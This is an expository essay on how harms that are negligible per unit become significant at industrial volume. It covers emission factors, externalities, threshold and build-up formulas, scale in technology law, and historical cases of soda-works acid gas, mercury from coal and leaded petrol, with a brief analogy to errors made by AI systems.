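# Cumulative Small Harms: Why Costs That Are Negligible in a Workshop Become Significant in Mass Production and in AI

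## The principle and the economics behind it

Cumulative harm is the total harm from many acts that are each minor. The idea matters in environmental policy and product safety because a harm too small to notice in one act can become large when people or machines repeat the act often enough.

Yeast turns sugar in the dough into carbon dioxide, which makes the bread rise, and ethanol, which evaporates in the oven. Ethanol is a volatile organic compound (VOC), a type of gas that helps form ozone near the ground. *Bakeries* (2015), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for estimating these emissions, gives a factor of 0.5 pounds of VOC per 1,000 pounds of bread for the straight-dough method, in which the baker mixes everything in one batch. A neighbourhood bakery that makes 500 pounds of bread a day this way releases a quarter of a pound of VOC. A single large plant can make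 up to 300,000 pounds of bread a day, according to EPA's *Alternative Control Technology Document for Bakery Oven Emissions* (1992). It would release 150 pounds of VOC by the same method. Commercial bakeries more often use the sponge-dough method, which ferments for longer and has a factor of 5 to 8 pounds, so the plant would more realistically release 1,500 to 2,400 pounds a day.

Each of these figures comes from one multiplication, an emission factor times the amount of bread. The general principle has the same form:

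H = N × h

H is the total harm, and N is the volume, or the number of units in a period. A unit is one instance of the activity, such as a pound of bread baked, a tonne of coal burned or a product sold. The harm per unit, h, is the average cost that one unit imposes, whoever bears it.

The equation is true by definition because h is an average. The substantive claim is that h stays the same as N grows, so that doubling the volume doubles the harm. This holds when the harm from one unit does not depend on how many others there are. A pollutant that builds up, or that does damage only above some threshold, does not meet this condition. h can also change because production at a different scale uses a different process. The plant's 1,500 pounds is 6,000 times the neighbourhood bakery's quarter-pound, with volume accounting for a factor of 600 and the dough method for a factor of ten.

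When people work by hand or in small batches, labour and time limit N, the number of times a process is repeated. At industrial scale, one standardised process runs in very large volume, and that limit disappears.

### When it is right to ignore a small harm

Measuring a harm and preventing it both cost money, and much of that cost is the same however much is produced. Testing a small bakery oven's emissions, for example, takes roughly as much work as testing a large one's. In 1985 and 1986, the air-quality agency for the San Francisco Bay Area tested 16 ovens at the region's seven large bakeries. EPA reports that the results ranged from 0.3 to 7.0 pounds of ethanol per 1,000 pounds of bread, and that a second study, by the American Institute of Baking, was needed to trace the variation mainly to yeast concentration and fermentation time.

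Suppose that measuring and preventing a harm has a fixed cost F, and that the effort removes the harm entirely. It pays only when

N × h > F

and the break-even volume is F divided by h. Take a harm of one cent per unit and a remedy that costs $50,000. They break even at 5 million units. A workshop that makes 2,000 units a year does $20 of harm a year and would need 2,500 years to reach that volume, so it would be a mistake for the workshop to buy the remedy: the same $50,000 would do more good almost anywhere else. A factory that makes 50 million units a year does $500,000 of harm a year and passes the break-even point in about five weeks. The product is identical in both places. (N and F have to cover the same period. If the remedy is a filter that lasts ten years, N is ten years' output.)

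Most real remedies also cost something to run and leave some of the harm in place. If a remedy removes a share e of the harm and costs c per unit to run, it pays when N × (e × h − c) > F. A remedy that removes 90 percent of the one-cent harm and costs half a cent per unit to run yields a net gain of 0.4 cents per unit, which raises the break-even volume to 12.5 million. If the running cost exceeds the harm removed, no volume is large enough. This limits the argument from scale, because higher volume spreads only the fixed cost over more units.

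Controlling emissions from bakery ovens costs less per ton when the oven is larger. EPA estimated the cost of catalytic oxidisers, which use a catalyst to burn off the ethanol, for a range of model ovens using the same dough formula. The smallest oven emitted 13 tons of volatile organic compounds (VOCs) a year and cost $36,000 a year to control. The largest emitted 63 tons and cost $72,000. At the 98 percent destruction rate that the agency assumed, each ton removed cost about $2,800 for the small oven and under $1,200 for the large one. If a ton of VOCs did $2,000 of damage (an invented figure, for illustration), it would be worth controlling only the large oven.

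Regulators set their thresholds in much this way. The Bay Area's 1989 rule required large bakeries to cut ethanol emissions by 90 percent, but exempted bakeries that made less than 100,000 pounds of bread a day and ovens that emitted less than 150 pounds of ethanol a day. The later EPA guide explains such exemptions on the grounds that controls on individual small ovens may not be economically feasible.

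N should be the number of units that one remedy covers, which may be far more than any one producer makes. Suppose 10,000 workshops each make 2,000 units a year and together do $200,000 of harm a year. Fitting each workshop with its own $50,000 device would cost $500 million, vastly more than the harm justifies. But if all of them buy the same ingredient, and a single $50,000 change to that ingredient removes the harm, the change pays for itself in three months. EPA described a similar approach in the bread trade in 1992. A major yeast manufacturer was testing an additive that would shorten fermentation and so lower emissions at every bakery that used it, though the first trials had not given consistently acceptable bread.

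Another reason to leave a harmful side effect alone is that a good one may offset it. Econlib, an online economics library, notes in its entry on externalities that many activities have both good and bad side effects. In such cases h should be the net figure, which may be close to zero.

### Private cost and social cost

In the break-even test, N × h includes harm to everybody. The factory owner's own calculation is narrower, because much of the harm may fall on strangers. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in the price. d'Arge and Hunt (1971), in *Environmental Pollution, Externalities, and Conventional Economic Wisdom*, use the example of a car. The buyer pays for the vehicle and the fuel, while other people get more traffic, more exhaust and a higher chance of an accident. A defect that injures the buyer is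 not an externality, because the harm stays inside the transaction and the buyer can, at least in principle, demand a lower price or a better product.

The standard account of the gap between private and social returns comes from the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou wrote that an industrialist is generally interested only in the private net product of an investment, which is what the investor gets back. The social net product also includes the investment's effects, good or bad, on other people. Self-interest directs resources to where the private return is highest, and this serves society only where the two products coincide. In the cases that matter most for cumulative harm, A sells a service to B and in doing so harms C, who cannot enforce compensation. Costs differ in the same way, since social cost is the producer's own cost plus the cost to outsiders.

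In the one-cent example, at 50 million units a year, the $50,000 remedy saves society $450,000 net in its first year. But if all the harm falls on outsiders, who are too scattered to bargain with the factory, the owner loses $50,000 by installing it and would lose the same amount at ten times the volume. The owner therefore has no break-even volume, and growth makes the remedy worth more to society without giving the owner any reason to install it.

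Rewriting the contract between A and B does not help either, since C is not a party to it. Pigou therefore looked to the state. Medema (2020) recounts in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?* that the most obvious instruments Pigou named were "bounties and taxes". A tax of one cent per unit would cost the factory $500,000 a year. If eliminating the harm also eliminated the tax, the owner would buy the remedy at once.

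### Why residuals are normal

Pigou thought that such gaps were found throughout the market system. Most of his successors disagreed, or at least left the subject out. According to Medema, a historian of economics, the journals published almost nothing on externalities of this kind between 1920 and the mid-1950s. In 1954 the economist Tibor Scitovsky classed smoke and noise as exceptional because regulation usually dealt with them. He thought the direct effects of one producer on another were unimportant because examples were so scarce; the best-known one was of bees feeding on a neighbour's apple blossom. William Baumol had already complained in 1952 that the profession was treating the whole category as "freakish exceptions" with hardly any explanation.

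Robert Ayres and Allen Kneese attacked this view in 1969 in an article entitled "Production, Consumption, and Externalities". Their starting point was physics. Matter is conserved, so production and consumption can change the form of a material but cannot make it vanish. People who "consume" a good use up the service it provides, and its substance is still there afterwards. Whatever an economy takes in must therefore either stay in use or come out as residuals, the leftover materials of production and consumption. As an equation:

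R = M + O − S

R is the weight of residuals, M the weight of fuels, food and raw materials entering the economy, O the oxygen drawn from the air, mainly by burning, and S the net addition to lasting stocks such as buildings and machines. Kneese (1968), in *Pollution and a Better Environment*, had set out the same balance a year earlier with figures for the United States. In 1965 the country took in about 4.3 billion tons of basic materials, including net imports. About 2.5 billion tons of that was "active" material, which excludes stone, gravel and other minerals used mostly for construction. Additions to stocks absorbed only 10 to 15 percent of a year's inputs. Perhaps three quarters of the active weight went into the air, mostly as carbon dioxide and water vapour. Kneese concluded that, because burning adds oxygen, an economy must dispose of a greater weight of residuals than it produces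 in materials.

Treatment changes where a residual goes. Kneese's example was household waste, about four pounds per person per day, of which three would burn. Burning the waste puts part of it into the air. Grinding up table scraps and flushing them away sends them to rivers or to a sewage works, which then has sludge to burn or bury. Recycling does reduce the flow of residuals, but some materials were recycled very little. According to Ayres (1994) in *Industrial Metabolism*, industry worldwide produced about 61.5 million tonnes of sulfur in 1988 and recycled less than 2 million. Almost all the rest ended up in the environment, much of it through fertiliser and waste acid.

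Conservation of mass shows that residuals are unavoidable. They lead to externalities because most of them go into air and water, which nobody owns and no market prices. Kneese later wrote that the price of using them is in effect zero, in an article for Resources for the Future, the Washington research institute where much of this work took place. Firms and households therefore use air and water for disposal as though they had no other value, and externalities occur wherever there is material production. The 1970 book by Kneese, Ayres and Ralph d'Arge described externalities as a normal and inevitable part of production and consumption rather than "isolated and somewhat freakish aberrations", a phrase quoted in Pethig (2003), *The ‘materials balance approach’ to pollution*.

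The argument gives strong grounds for believing that residuals exist but weaker grounds for judging the damage they do. Equal weights of residuals can do unequal damage, since sulfur dioxide is a serious pollutant and water vapour is not. The 1969 model also fixed the amount of each residual per unit of output, so the only way to reduce a residual was to make less of the product. This is H = N × h with h held constant. Ayres and Kneese knew that this was a simplification, since investment or a change of raw materials can alter the ratio. Pethig adds that a model without such flexibility is likely to overstate the severity of pollution, because a producer who cannot reduce the weight of residuals may still be able to switch to less harmful ones. The materials balance does not give a value for h, so h still has to be measured.

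Economic theory managed without residuals for so long partly because the damage was small. Kneese observed that for most of American history residuals caused concern only in unusual instances, because there was so much space and flowing water to dilute them. d'Arge and Hunt allowed that this complacency may have been warranted while economies were largely agrarian. Pethig likewise says that theory could acceptably leave residuals out as long as the environmental damage was negligible. The reasoning resembles that for ignoring a small harm in a workshop. An extra term makes a model harder to use, and it adds almost no accuracy while N × h is close to zero.

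But the damage was not negligible everywhere. Pigou had listed smoke among his cases in 1920, and Kneese himself called the smoke of early twentieth-century Pittsburgh spectacular. Medema thinks the supposed unimportance of externalities explains economists' neglect of them only partially at best. He also gives weight to the Depression and the war, which occupied economists for some fifteen years, and to a growing taste for elegant models of competitive equilibrium, which externalities would have spoiled. Very few of the economists who called externalities unimportant had studied an actual case of pollution. Their neglect may well have been reasonable when volume was low, but it continued after volume rose because hardly anyone checked again.

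### The counterparts in AI

For an AI system that answers requests, the unit is one request answered and the volume is the number of requests in a period. The residual is whatever an answer produces besides the help the user wanted. Some of it is physical, such as heat from the servers and emissions from the power stations that supply them, and the materials balance applies to this part as it does in any other industry. The rest, such as false statements and bad advice, is a residual only by analogy. No conservation law requires a fixed number of errors per million answers, and a developer who improves a model may lower the error rate for every user at once. The claim that small errors in AI add up to significant harm therefore needs to be tested with evidence on how often the errors occur, how much harm each one does, and whether they occur independently of one another.

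## How total harm grows as volume grows

The harm per unit often changes as volume grows. A river can clean up a little sewage but not a lot, and some pollutants build up because they leave the environment much more slowly than they enter it. Each case needs its own formula, and using the wrong one can lead someone to badly misjudge the harm when a workshop grows into a factory.

### Proportional harm, thresholds and build-up

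In the simplest case harm is proportional to volume:

H = N × h, with h constant

Suppose an unwanted message takes each recipient three seconds to delete. A thousand recipients lose 50 minutes in total, and a billion lose about 95 years. The billionth message does as much harm as the first, so the harm per message, h, can be measured carefully on a small sample and used for any volume.

Other harms begin only above a certain volume. Bacteria in a river digest organic waste such as sewage, using oxygen that the water then takes up again from the air. The amount of waste that the river can handle in this way is its assimilative capacity. If K is that capacity and k is the damage from each unit beyond it, then

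H = 0 when N is K or less

H = k × (N − K) when N is more than K

Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of waste a day without harm, and each further kilogram does $5 of damage. Twenty workshops that each release a kilogram a day do no damage. A factory that releases 150 kilograms a day does $250 of damage, and one that releases 300 kilograms does $1,000, so doubling the volume quadruples the damage. The average damage per kilogram is zero for the workshops, $1.67 for the smaller factory and $3.33 for the larger one. A test at the workshops would correctly find no harm, but it would not predict the damage from either factory.

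How much waste an environment can absorb depends on where the waste goes. Peterson, Chan and colleagues point out in *Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (1987) that farmers can spread manure on land year after year, normally without cumulative harm, because microbes in the soil break it down. Large quantities of manure in a lake or river may well do lasting damage.

Capacity is also shared, so N has to include everybody's waste. The same twenty workshops would do $100 of damage a day on a river that already carried 100 kilograms of waste. According to *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, part of a handbook for US federal agencies, the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Assessments that take one project at a time tend to miss such combined effects. In a study the handbook cites, only 35 of 89 environmental assessments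 that agencies announced in the first half of 1992 mentioned cumulative effects.

In practice K is hard to find. The National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, warned in *Ecological Knowledge and Environmental Problem-Solving* (1986) that thresholds are sometimes "not apparent until after they have been crossed". K can also change. In eastern Canada, foresters used insecticide to suppress the spruce budworm, which saved the pulp and paper industry in the short run but left the forests vulnerable to larger outbreaks than undisturbed forests would suffer. The formula assumes that the damage stops when volume falls back below K, but overgrazed land, for example, may resist new plant species even after the grazing ends.

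Institutions also have limited capacity. A complaints office that can settle 100 cases a day keeps up if it receives 90. If it receives 110, only 10 percent more than it can settle, ten cases are added to the queue every day. After a working year of 250 days, the backlog is 2,500 cases and each new complainant waits 25 working days.

Some pollutants build up in a similar way. Let e be the amount that enters the environment each year, S the stock already there, and d the share of the stock that breaks down or leaves each year. The stock grows by e and shrinks by d × S. It stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at

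S = e / d

With an inflow of one tonne a year, a pollutant that loses half its stock every year settles at two tonnes. One that loses 1 percent settles at 100 tonnes, and one that loses 0.1 percent settles at 1,000. If nothing removes the pollutant, the stock grows for as long as the inflow lasts. Peterson and colleagues describe the same condition as adding a material faster than it can dissipate. They would not expect repeated releases of radioactive substances with extremely short half-lives to have cumulative effects. Those substances lose nearly all their stock each year, while chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common as refrigerants, lose very little.

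Slow removal also delays the warning, because the stock takes longer to approach its final level. With an inflow of 1 tonne a year and a removal rate of 1 percent a year, the stock is under 10 tonnes after ten years and takes 69 years to reach 50 tonnes, half its final level. If the inflow then stops, the stock takes another 69 years to halve.

A stock may also spread unevenly. Peterson and colleagues reproduce measurements from a Canadian lake that received low-level atomic waste. The concentration of strontium-90, a radioactive metal, was 3,000 times as high in perch bones as in the water, but only five times as high in perch flesh. An average for the whole lake would not have shown these differences.

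If each tonne of stock does a fixed amount of damage a year, the eventual harm is still proportional to volume, because twice the inflow produces twice the stock. Build-up increases h and delays the harm. If 1 percent of the stock is removed each year, a tonne does 100 times as much damage over its life as in its first year.

Volume has a greater effect when a stock also has a threshold. Suppose that damage begins at 50 tonnes. Workshops that together release 0.4 tonnes a year will never cause any, because their stock settles at 40 tonnes. A factory that releases one tonne a year does no damage for 68 years and then starts to, even though it still releases the same amount each year.

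### The five types of 1986

Environmental scientists have their own classification, with five types of cumulative effect. A workshop of US and Canadian researchers listed them in a 1986 report, and the National Research Council's committee used the same five that year. The definitions below follow *An Introduction to Cumulative Effects Assessment* (2001), a training text for countries in the Mekong basin. The examples come from Peterson and colleagues and the US handbook.

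| Type | Meaning | Example | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-crowded | Disturbances come too close together in time for the system to recover | Loggers cut a forest faster than it regrows | Build-up |
| Space-crowded | Disturbances are so close together that their effects overlap | Many scattered sources pollute the same stream | Threshold |
| Synergistic | Different disturbances do more harm together than separately | Nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons form smog in sunlight | None of the three |
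| Indirect | Effects appear later or farther away | Shops and offices follow a new highway | Any of the three |
| Nibbling | Many similar actions each make a small change | Landowners fill in wetlands one permit at a time | Proportional, until a threshold |

The stock formula applies to time-crowding because losses that outpace recovery build up the way a pollutant does when it is added faster than it is removed. If loggers clear one square kilometre a year and 2 percent of the cleared land recovers each year, the cleared area settles at 50 square kilometres. Nibbling is proportional in that each permit removes its own piece of wetland. But if filled wetland never comes back, the total loss is all the wetland filled under every permit ever issued.

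Synergy needs an extra term, because the harm depends on two activities at once:

H = a × N₁ + b × N₂ + c × N₁ × N₂

With a and b equal to 1 and c equal to 0.1, ten units of each activity do 30 units of harm, compared with 20 if the activities didn't interact. Twenty units of each do 80. The harm per unit of each activity depends on how much of the other is going on. Interactions can also reduce harm, in which case c is negative.

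These matches are loose because the 1986 types describe how disturbances meet in time and space, while the formulas describe how the total responds to volume. The types also overlap. The US handbook gives logging as an example of time-crowding, while Lane, Wallace and colleagues (1988), in *Reference Guide to Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, give forest clearcutting as an example of space-crowding. Peterson and colleagues found little reason to treat indirect effects as a separate type. The handbook later expanded the list to eight types, with separate entries for time lags and thresholds, and noted that researchers had not agreed on a standard version.

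In a particular case, it is useful to ask who or what is harmed. A National Academies committee studying oil and gas development in northern Alaska first specified which actions and what scales of time and space to consider. It then identified the organisms, communities and environments affected, and determined how large the effects on each were and whether they were accumulating or interacting.

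### Benefits grow too

There is a serious objection to worrying about large totals. If each unit brings a benefit b as well as a harm h, the net benefit is

N × b − N × h = N × (b − h)

When harm and benefit are both proportional to volume, growth doesn't change whether an activity does more good than harm. Suppose that a loaf is worth 50 cents more to its buyer than it cost to make, and does one cent of harm to other people. A billion loaves do $10 million of harm and bring $500 million of benefit. If the harm were 60 cents a loaf, baking would be a mistake even in a workshop, though the small total would make the mistake easy to overlook. Anyone who quotes the total harm should therefore also give the total benefit.

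Benefits can grow faster than volume. McKenna and Hartzog (2026) say in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* that training an AI model is basically worthless until the amount of training data reaches a massive scale. A social network also becomes more useful to each member as others join.

When harm has a threshold, an activity that is beneficial at low volume can become harmful at high volume. The river in the earlier example can handle 100 kilograms of waste a day, and each kilogram beyond that does $5 of damage. If the production behind each kilogram is worth $2, the net benefit is $200 a day at 100 kilograms and $50 at 150, and at 200 there is a net loss of $100. The activity as a whole becomes harmful at about 167 kilograms, but this supports a limit of 100 rather than a ban, because the first 100 kilograms do no damage and each further kilogram adds $2 of value and $5 of damage.

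Build-up alone does not explain why an activity can do more good than harm at low volume but not at high volume. Suppose a pollutant does five cents of damage per tonne per year, 1 percent of it disappears each year, and the production behind each tonne is worth $2. The benefit is 40 times the harm in the first year, but each tonne does $5 of damage over its whole life (counting future damage at full value). The activity therefore does more harm than good at any volume, and it looked worthwhile only because most of the harm comes later. Build-up does make the balance of good and harm depend on volume when the stock also has a threshold, as with the workshops whose stock never passed 40 tonnes.

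The people harmed may also be different from the people who benefit. If each unit of a product gives its buyer $1 of benefit and does 50 cents of harm, spread evenly across the same 100 neighbours, then at 1,000 units a year each neighbour loses $5 and may well get it back as a customer. At a million units a year, each neighbour loses $5,000 while the buyers gain $1 million between them. Total benefit is twice total harm in both cases. Someone who cares only about total benefit minus total harm has no reason to object to the factory, but someone who cares about fairness does, unless the neighbours receive compensation.

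Finally, higher volume can make a remedy worth its fixed cost, as with the $50,000 device that paid for itself only above 5 million units. American negligence law makes a similar comparison. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, omitting a precaution is negligent if the probability of harm times the size of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution. The cost of putting a guard on every machine grows in step with the expected harm, so volume makes no difference. But when the precaution is a single design change, high volume can make omitting it negligent, and the owner should then change the design and keep making the product.

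Legal scholar Paul Ohm, whom McKenna and Hartzog discuss, thinks the law is too attached to proportional harm. For example, it may set a penalty of $10,000 for each victim of wiretapping, however large the offender. Ohm argues that people might feel more driven to prevent a small harm to a million users out of a billion than the same harm to ten users out of ten thousand. This argument is open to the objection about benefits, since the rate of injury is the same and the larger platform also serves 100,000 times as many people. His better argument is that size brings power. A platform with a billion users can have more than 100 times the power of one with ten million, so its capacity for harm may grow faster than its user numbers.

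### More of the same harm, or a different harm

The law professors McKenna and Hartzog distinguish between "scale is more" and "scale is different". In the first case, the same kinds of effect increase with the amount of an activity, though not necessarily in proportion, and the costs may eventually exceed the benefits. In the second case, new kinds of effect appear.

They describe four ways scale can change a problem. One is by changing who is affected. A single browsing history usually reveals little about anyone else, but a company with millions of them can find patterns and apply them to people whose data it never collected. Multiplying the harm to each data subject by the number of data subjects leaves these people out.

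Scale can also create problems that do not exist at low volume. Besides misleading their readers, large numbers of false stories may lead people to doubt that anything is true. McKenna and Hartzog also cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that an arbitrary algorithm becomes a moral problem once many employers or lenders adopt it.

Assumptions about costs and benefits that hold for a single case may also fail at high volume. Privacy law often relies on asking people for consent, which seems reasonable for any one website. But people cannot give meaningful consent when thousands of websites ask for it, so each request is worth less because of the others. "Dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users, may each seem like a minor annoyance, but together they may make people distrust the whole internet.

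Fourth, higher volume changes which remedies work. Individual lawsuits can deal with a few deceptive statements but not with automated misinformation. Class actions add up the harms to everyone in the class, but they don't have to address harm to people outside it.

McKenna and Hartzog use herd immunity to show where "different" begins. A disease stops spreading once enough of a population is immune, and they argue that reaching 80 percent of the necessary vaccination rate does not produce 80 percent of this effect. The standard arithmetic of epidemics supports them only in part. Suppose that each infected person would pass a disease to four others if nobody were immune, and that the vaccine works perfectly. An outbreak shrinks once more than 75 percent of people are vaccinated. At 60 percent, which is 80 percent of that rate, each case leads to 1.6 new cases instead of four. The disease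 still spreads, but more slowly and to fewer people, so much of the benefit arrives gradually. The change from outbreaks that grow to outbreaks that die out is sudden, and a threshold formula can describe it without any new kind of effect.

New COVID-19 variants show how an increase in infections can lead to a different kind of harm. Each infection gave the virus another chance to mutate, and as it kept circulating, strains emerged that existing vaccines did not cover. A strain that infects vaccinated people is a new harm, which nobody could have found by counting cases of the old strain.

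Sidewalk robots, another of their examples, are harder to classify. A few are a nuisance to walk around. McKenna and Hartzog suggest that large numbers could clog the pavements and change the character of a walkable neighbourhood, though they do not estimate how many robots that would take. Congestion by itself is a threshold effect, since a pavement, like a river, has a limited capacity. If residents give up walking and local shops lose their customers, the loss no longer resembles the inconvenience of stepping around robots many times. Whether this counts as "more" or "different" depends on how one describes the harm. The same is true of the overloaded river, where the oxygen falls gradually but the fish die only when it gets too low. The distinction is therefore most useful as a warning that a list of harms drawn up at low volume may be incomplete, and that measuring h precisely for each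 item on it will not reveal what is missing.

Scale can also reduce harm, because people adapt to what is common. Electric cars were at first a danger to pedestrians, who were used to listening for engines, so regulators required artificial engine noise. McKenna and Hartzog observe that this remedy makes sense only once there are enough electric cars to shape what people expect, and that if all cars were electric, pedestrians would probably not rely on engine sound. In a rough model, the danger from each quiet car is proportional to the share of noisy cars on the road. If ten of 100 cars are quiet, they do 9 units of harm in total, while 50 quiet cars do 25 and 90 do 9. A forecast that assumed a constant h, based on the first ten quiet cars, would predict 81 units of harm from 90 instead of 9.

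Adapting can cause harm of its own. When online platforms received too many copyright complaints to handle one by one, they had a strong incentive to build automated filters, which are faster but also block some legitimate uses. People may also adapt by no longer objecting. Hartzog and two co-authors have argued that constant exposure to surveillance leads people to take it for granted, so a fall in complaints is poor evidence that the harm per unit has fallen.

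## Four pollutants that industry made significant

Four pollutants are documented well enough to put real numbers into these formulas: acid gas from soda works, mercury from coal, lead from petrol, and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damaged the ozone layer.

### Acid gas from soda works

Makers of glass, soap and textiles need soda ash, or sodium carbonate. For much of the nineteenth century, British manufacturers made it by a process Nicolas Leblanc invented in France in 1791. They treated common salt with sulfuric acid, then heated the product with coal and limestone. The first step gave off hydrogen chloride, then called muriatic acid gas.

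Making each molecule of soda ash produces two molecules of hydrogen chloride, so each tonne of soda yields about 0.69 tonnes of gas. That ratio is high, and the gas was a minor problem only while people made soda by the kilogram. By 1852 Britain was making about 140,000 tons a year, which would have released about 96,000 tons of gas without controls.

The harm was easy to see because plants died downwind of the works. As demand for soda grew, the acid caused extensive damage to vegetation, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *England passes first Alkali Acts*. In 1836 the manufacturer William Gossage had already shown how to wash the gas out by passing it up a tower against a flow of water. But owners had little reason to pay for a tower, because the dying trees usually belonged to somebody else. After landowners complained, Parliament passed the Alkali Act 1863, which required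 every works to condense at least 95 percent of its gas and created a small inspectorate to check.

A percentage rule limits the harm per unit but not the number of units, so growth in output could have cancelled the benefit. Nationally, it probably did not. If a works had previously released all its gas, its output would have had to grow twentyfold before the permitted 5 percent equalled the old total. British output in the 1870s was about 200,000 tons a year, only some 40 percent above the 1852 figure, and with full compliance about 6,900 tons of gas would have escaped each year. Some works had installed towers before 1863, so the true starting point was lower than 96,000 tons. But even if works had already been condensing three quarters of the gas, output would have had to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit. The Environment & Society Portal also concludes that the Alkali Acts significantly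 reduced emissions despite several loopholes. A town where several works expanded at once may have fared worse than the country as a whole.

The percentage was also awkward to enforce, since an inspector had to know how much gas a works had produced as well as how much had escaped. An Act of 1874 therefore limited the acid in each cubic foot of escaping air to one fifth of a grain (0.013 grams), which an inspector could check at the chimney. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* describes this limit as a replacement for the percentage. If so, the percentage was later restored, because the *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* imposed both limits.

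The 1874 limit did not cap the total either. It was equivalent to 0.46 grams of acid per cubic metre of chimney gas, so a works twice as large could release twice as much. This mattered because production was shifting to larger works. According to a nineteenth-century account of the inspectors' work, republished by HackerNoon, a fall in the number of works did not necessarily mean a fall in production, since the larger works were growing while the smaller ones closed.

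Manufacturers found that they could turn the captured acid into bleaching powder and sell it, which gave them a reason of their own to collect it. The Solvay process, which makes soda without giving off hydrogen chloride, then gradually replaced the Leblanc process.

### Mercury in coal

A tonne of coal contains roughly 0.1 grams of mercury, or one part in ten million, though the amount varies a good deal between coalfields. A blacksmith who burned ten tonnes a year would have released a gram at most. The world burned about 7.7 billion tonnes of coal in 2015, so a simple estimate of the mercury released is

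0.1 grams × 7.7 billion = 770 tonnes

The United Nations inventory for the same year gives a lower figure. It puts mercury emissions to the air from 17 sectors of human activity at about 2,220 tonnes, according to a summary by the research institute IISD. The *Global Mercury Assessment 2018* attributes 21 percent of the total, or about 470 tonnes, to coal burning, the second largest source after small-scale gold mining.

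About 300 tonnes, or 40 percent of the simple estimate, is therefore missing. Washing coal removes some of this mercury, along with other impurities, before the coal reaches the furnace. Some stays in the ash. Filters and scrubbers that power stations installed to control dust and sulfur dioxide also catch some mercury. A presentation on coal plants for the Minamata Convention (2025), the international treaty on mercury, calls this a "co-benefit". As Kneese's materials balance implies, the captured mercury still exists, in ash and scrubber waste that somebody has to store.

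The 470 tonnes is itself an estimate. Nobody measures the mercury at every chimney, so inventory compilers multiply the fuel burned by a typical mercury content and subtract what they think the controls catch. According to the *Global Mercury Assessment 2013*, they looked more closely at the mercury content of fuels in different countries for the 2010 inventory and arrived at a world total of 1,960 tonnes. According to the 2018 assessment, emissions in 2015 were about 20 percent higher than updated estimates for 2010, which implies that the compilers had since lowered the 2010 figure to about 1,850 tonnes. Both calculations for coal start by multiplying fuel burned by mercury content, so the inventory can explain the gap but cannot independently confirm the result.

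Controls can bring the harm per unit far below the world average. US coal plants released more than 4,800 pounds of mercury in 2025, or about 2.2 tonnes, according to an analysis of government data in The New York Times' *As Coal Rebounds, More Toxic Mercury Is in the Air* (2026). If they burned about 400 million tonnes of coal, each tonne released between 0.005 and 0.006 grams. The world average in 2015 was about 0.06 grams. Yet US emissions rose by about 9 percent in 2025 because demand for power rose sharply.

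The same thing happened on a larger scale between 2010 and 2015, when mercury emissions fell modestly in North America and the European Union, but economic growth, particularly in Asia, and the use and disposal of products containing mercury more than offset the reductions. Emissions have since declined in China as well, but the Global South has offset the declines there and in the Global North, according to Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Declines in anthropogenic mercury emissions*.

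The tonnage of mercury released is a poor measure of harm, because the main danger arises later and elsewhere. In lakes, rivers and seas, mercury turns into methylmercury, which is more toxic and accumulates in fish. This delay and distance also made coal's contribution hard to discover. Doctors could trace the disaster at Minamata, Japan, to a chemical factory's waste water because the victims lived around one bay. Scientists took airborne mercury seriously only after they found contaminated fish in lakes far from any factory. The Minamata Convention, named after the disaster, came into force in 2017. Its *OESG Scientific Report* (2026) explains that the treaty's scientific advisers must report on mercury levels in the environment and in vulnerable populations. These levels indicate harm more directly than tonnage does.

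### Lead in petrol

From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. In the early 1970s, a US gallon of petrol contained two to three grams of lead. Americans burned around 100 billion gallons a year, so more than 200,000 tonnes of lead went through their engines, and much of it left through the exhaust.

In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors recognised lead poisoning in children by symptoms such as abdominal pain and brain damage, which appeared at 60 to 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) or more, and they associated it with old paint. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes scepticism among public health specialists about regulating lead in petrol. Many worried that it would draw attention and money away from lead paint.

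Nearly every child carried some lead, even if too little to cause symptoms. A US survey between 1976 and 1980 found that almost 80 percent of children aged six months to five years had more than 10 µg/dL in their blood, and 99.8 percent had more than 5 µg/dL, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. That review puts the natural, pre-industrial level at 0.016 µg/dL.

In the 1970s the official threshold for concern about blood lead was 60 µg/dL. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared groups of children who had no signs of poisoning, using the lead in their teeth as a record of past exposure. Children with more lead had lower IQ scores, worse language processing and worse behaviour at school. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* describes the study and says that a 1990 analysis combining twelve later studies supported it. All of this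 evidence is observational, and poorer children tend to have both more lead and other disadvantages, so any single study could mislead. The case for harm rests on studies in several countries repeatedly finding the same relationship, with no sign of a safe level. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* describes a study of over 4,000 children in which maths and reading scores fell as blood lead rose, even among children with less than 5 µg/dL.

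The first few micrograms of lead seem to do the most damage, whereas a river can absorb a little waste. A study cited in *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* estimated that children lost 7.4 IQ points as their blood lead rose from 0 to 10 µg/dL, and another 2.5 between 10 and 30. On these figures, one child at 30 µg/dL loses 9.9 points, while three children at 10 lose a total of 22.2. Petrol spread lead thinly over almost everyone, which did more damage than the same amount would have done in the blood of a few.

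McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure. That is an average of about 2.6 points across some 320 million people, and people born in the late 1960s lost an average of nearly six. National surveys had measured blood lead only since 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier children's levels from how much leaded petrol the country was using. They then converted each age group's blood lead into lost IQ points, using the relationship found in earlier research, and added up the losses. More than 170 million people had childhood blood lead above 5 µg/dL, the US reference level in 2015. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* cites the 824 million figure as historical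 context.

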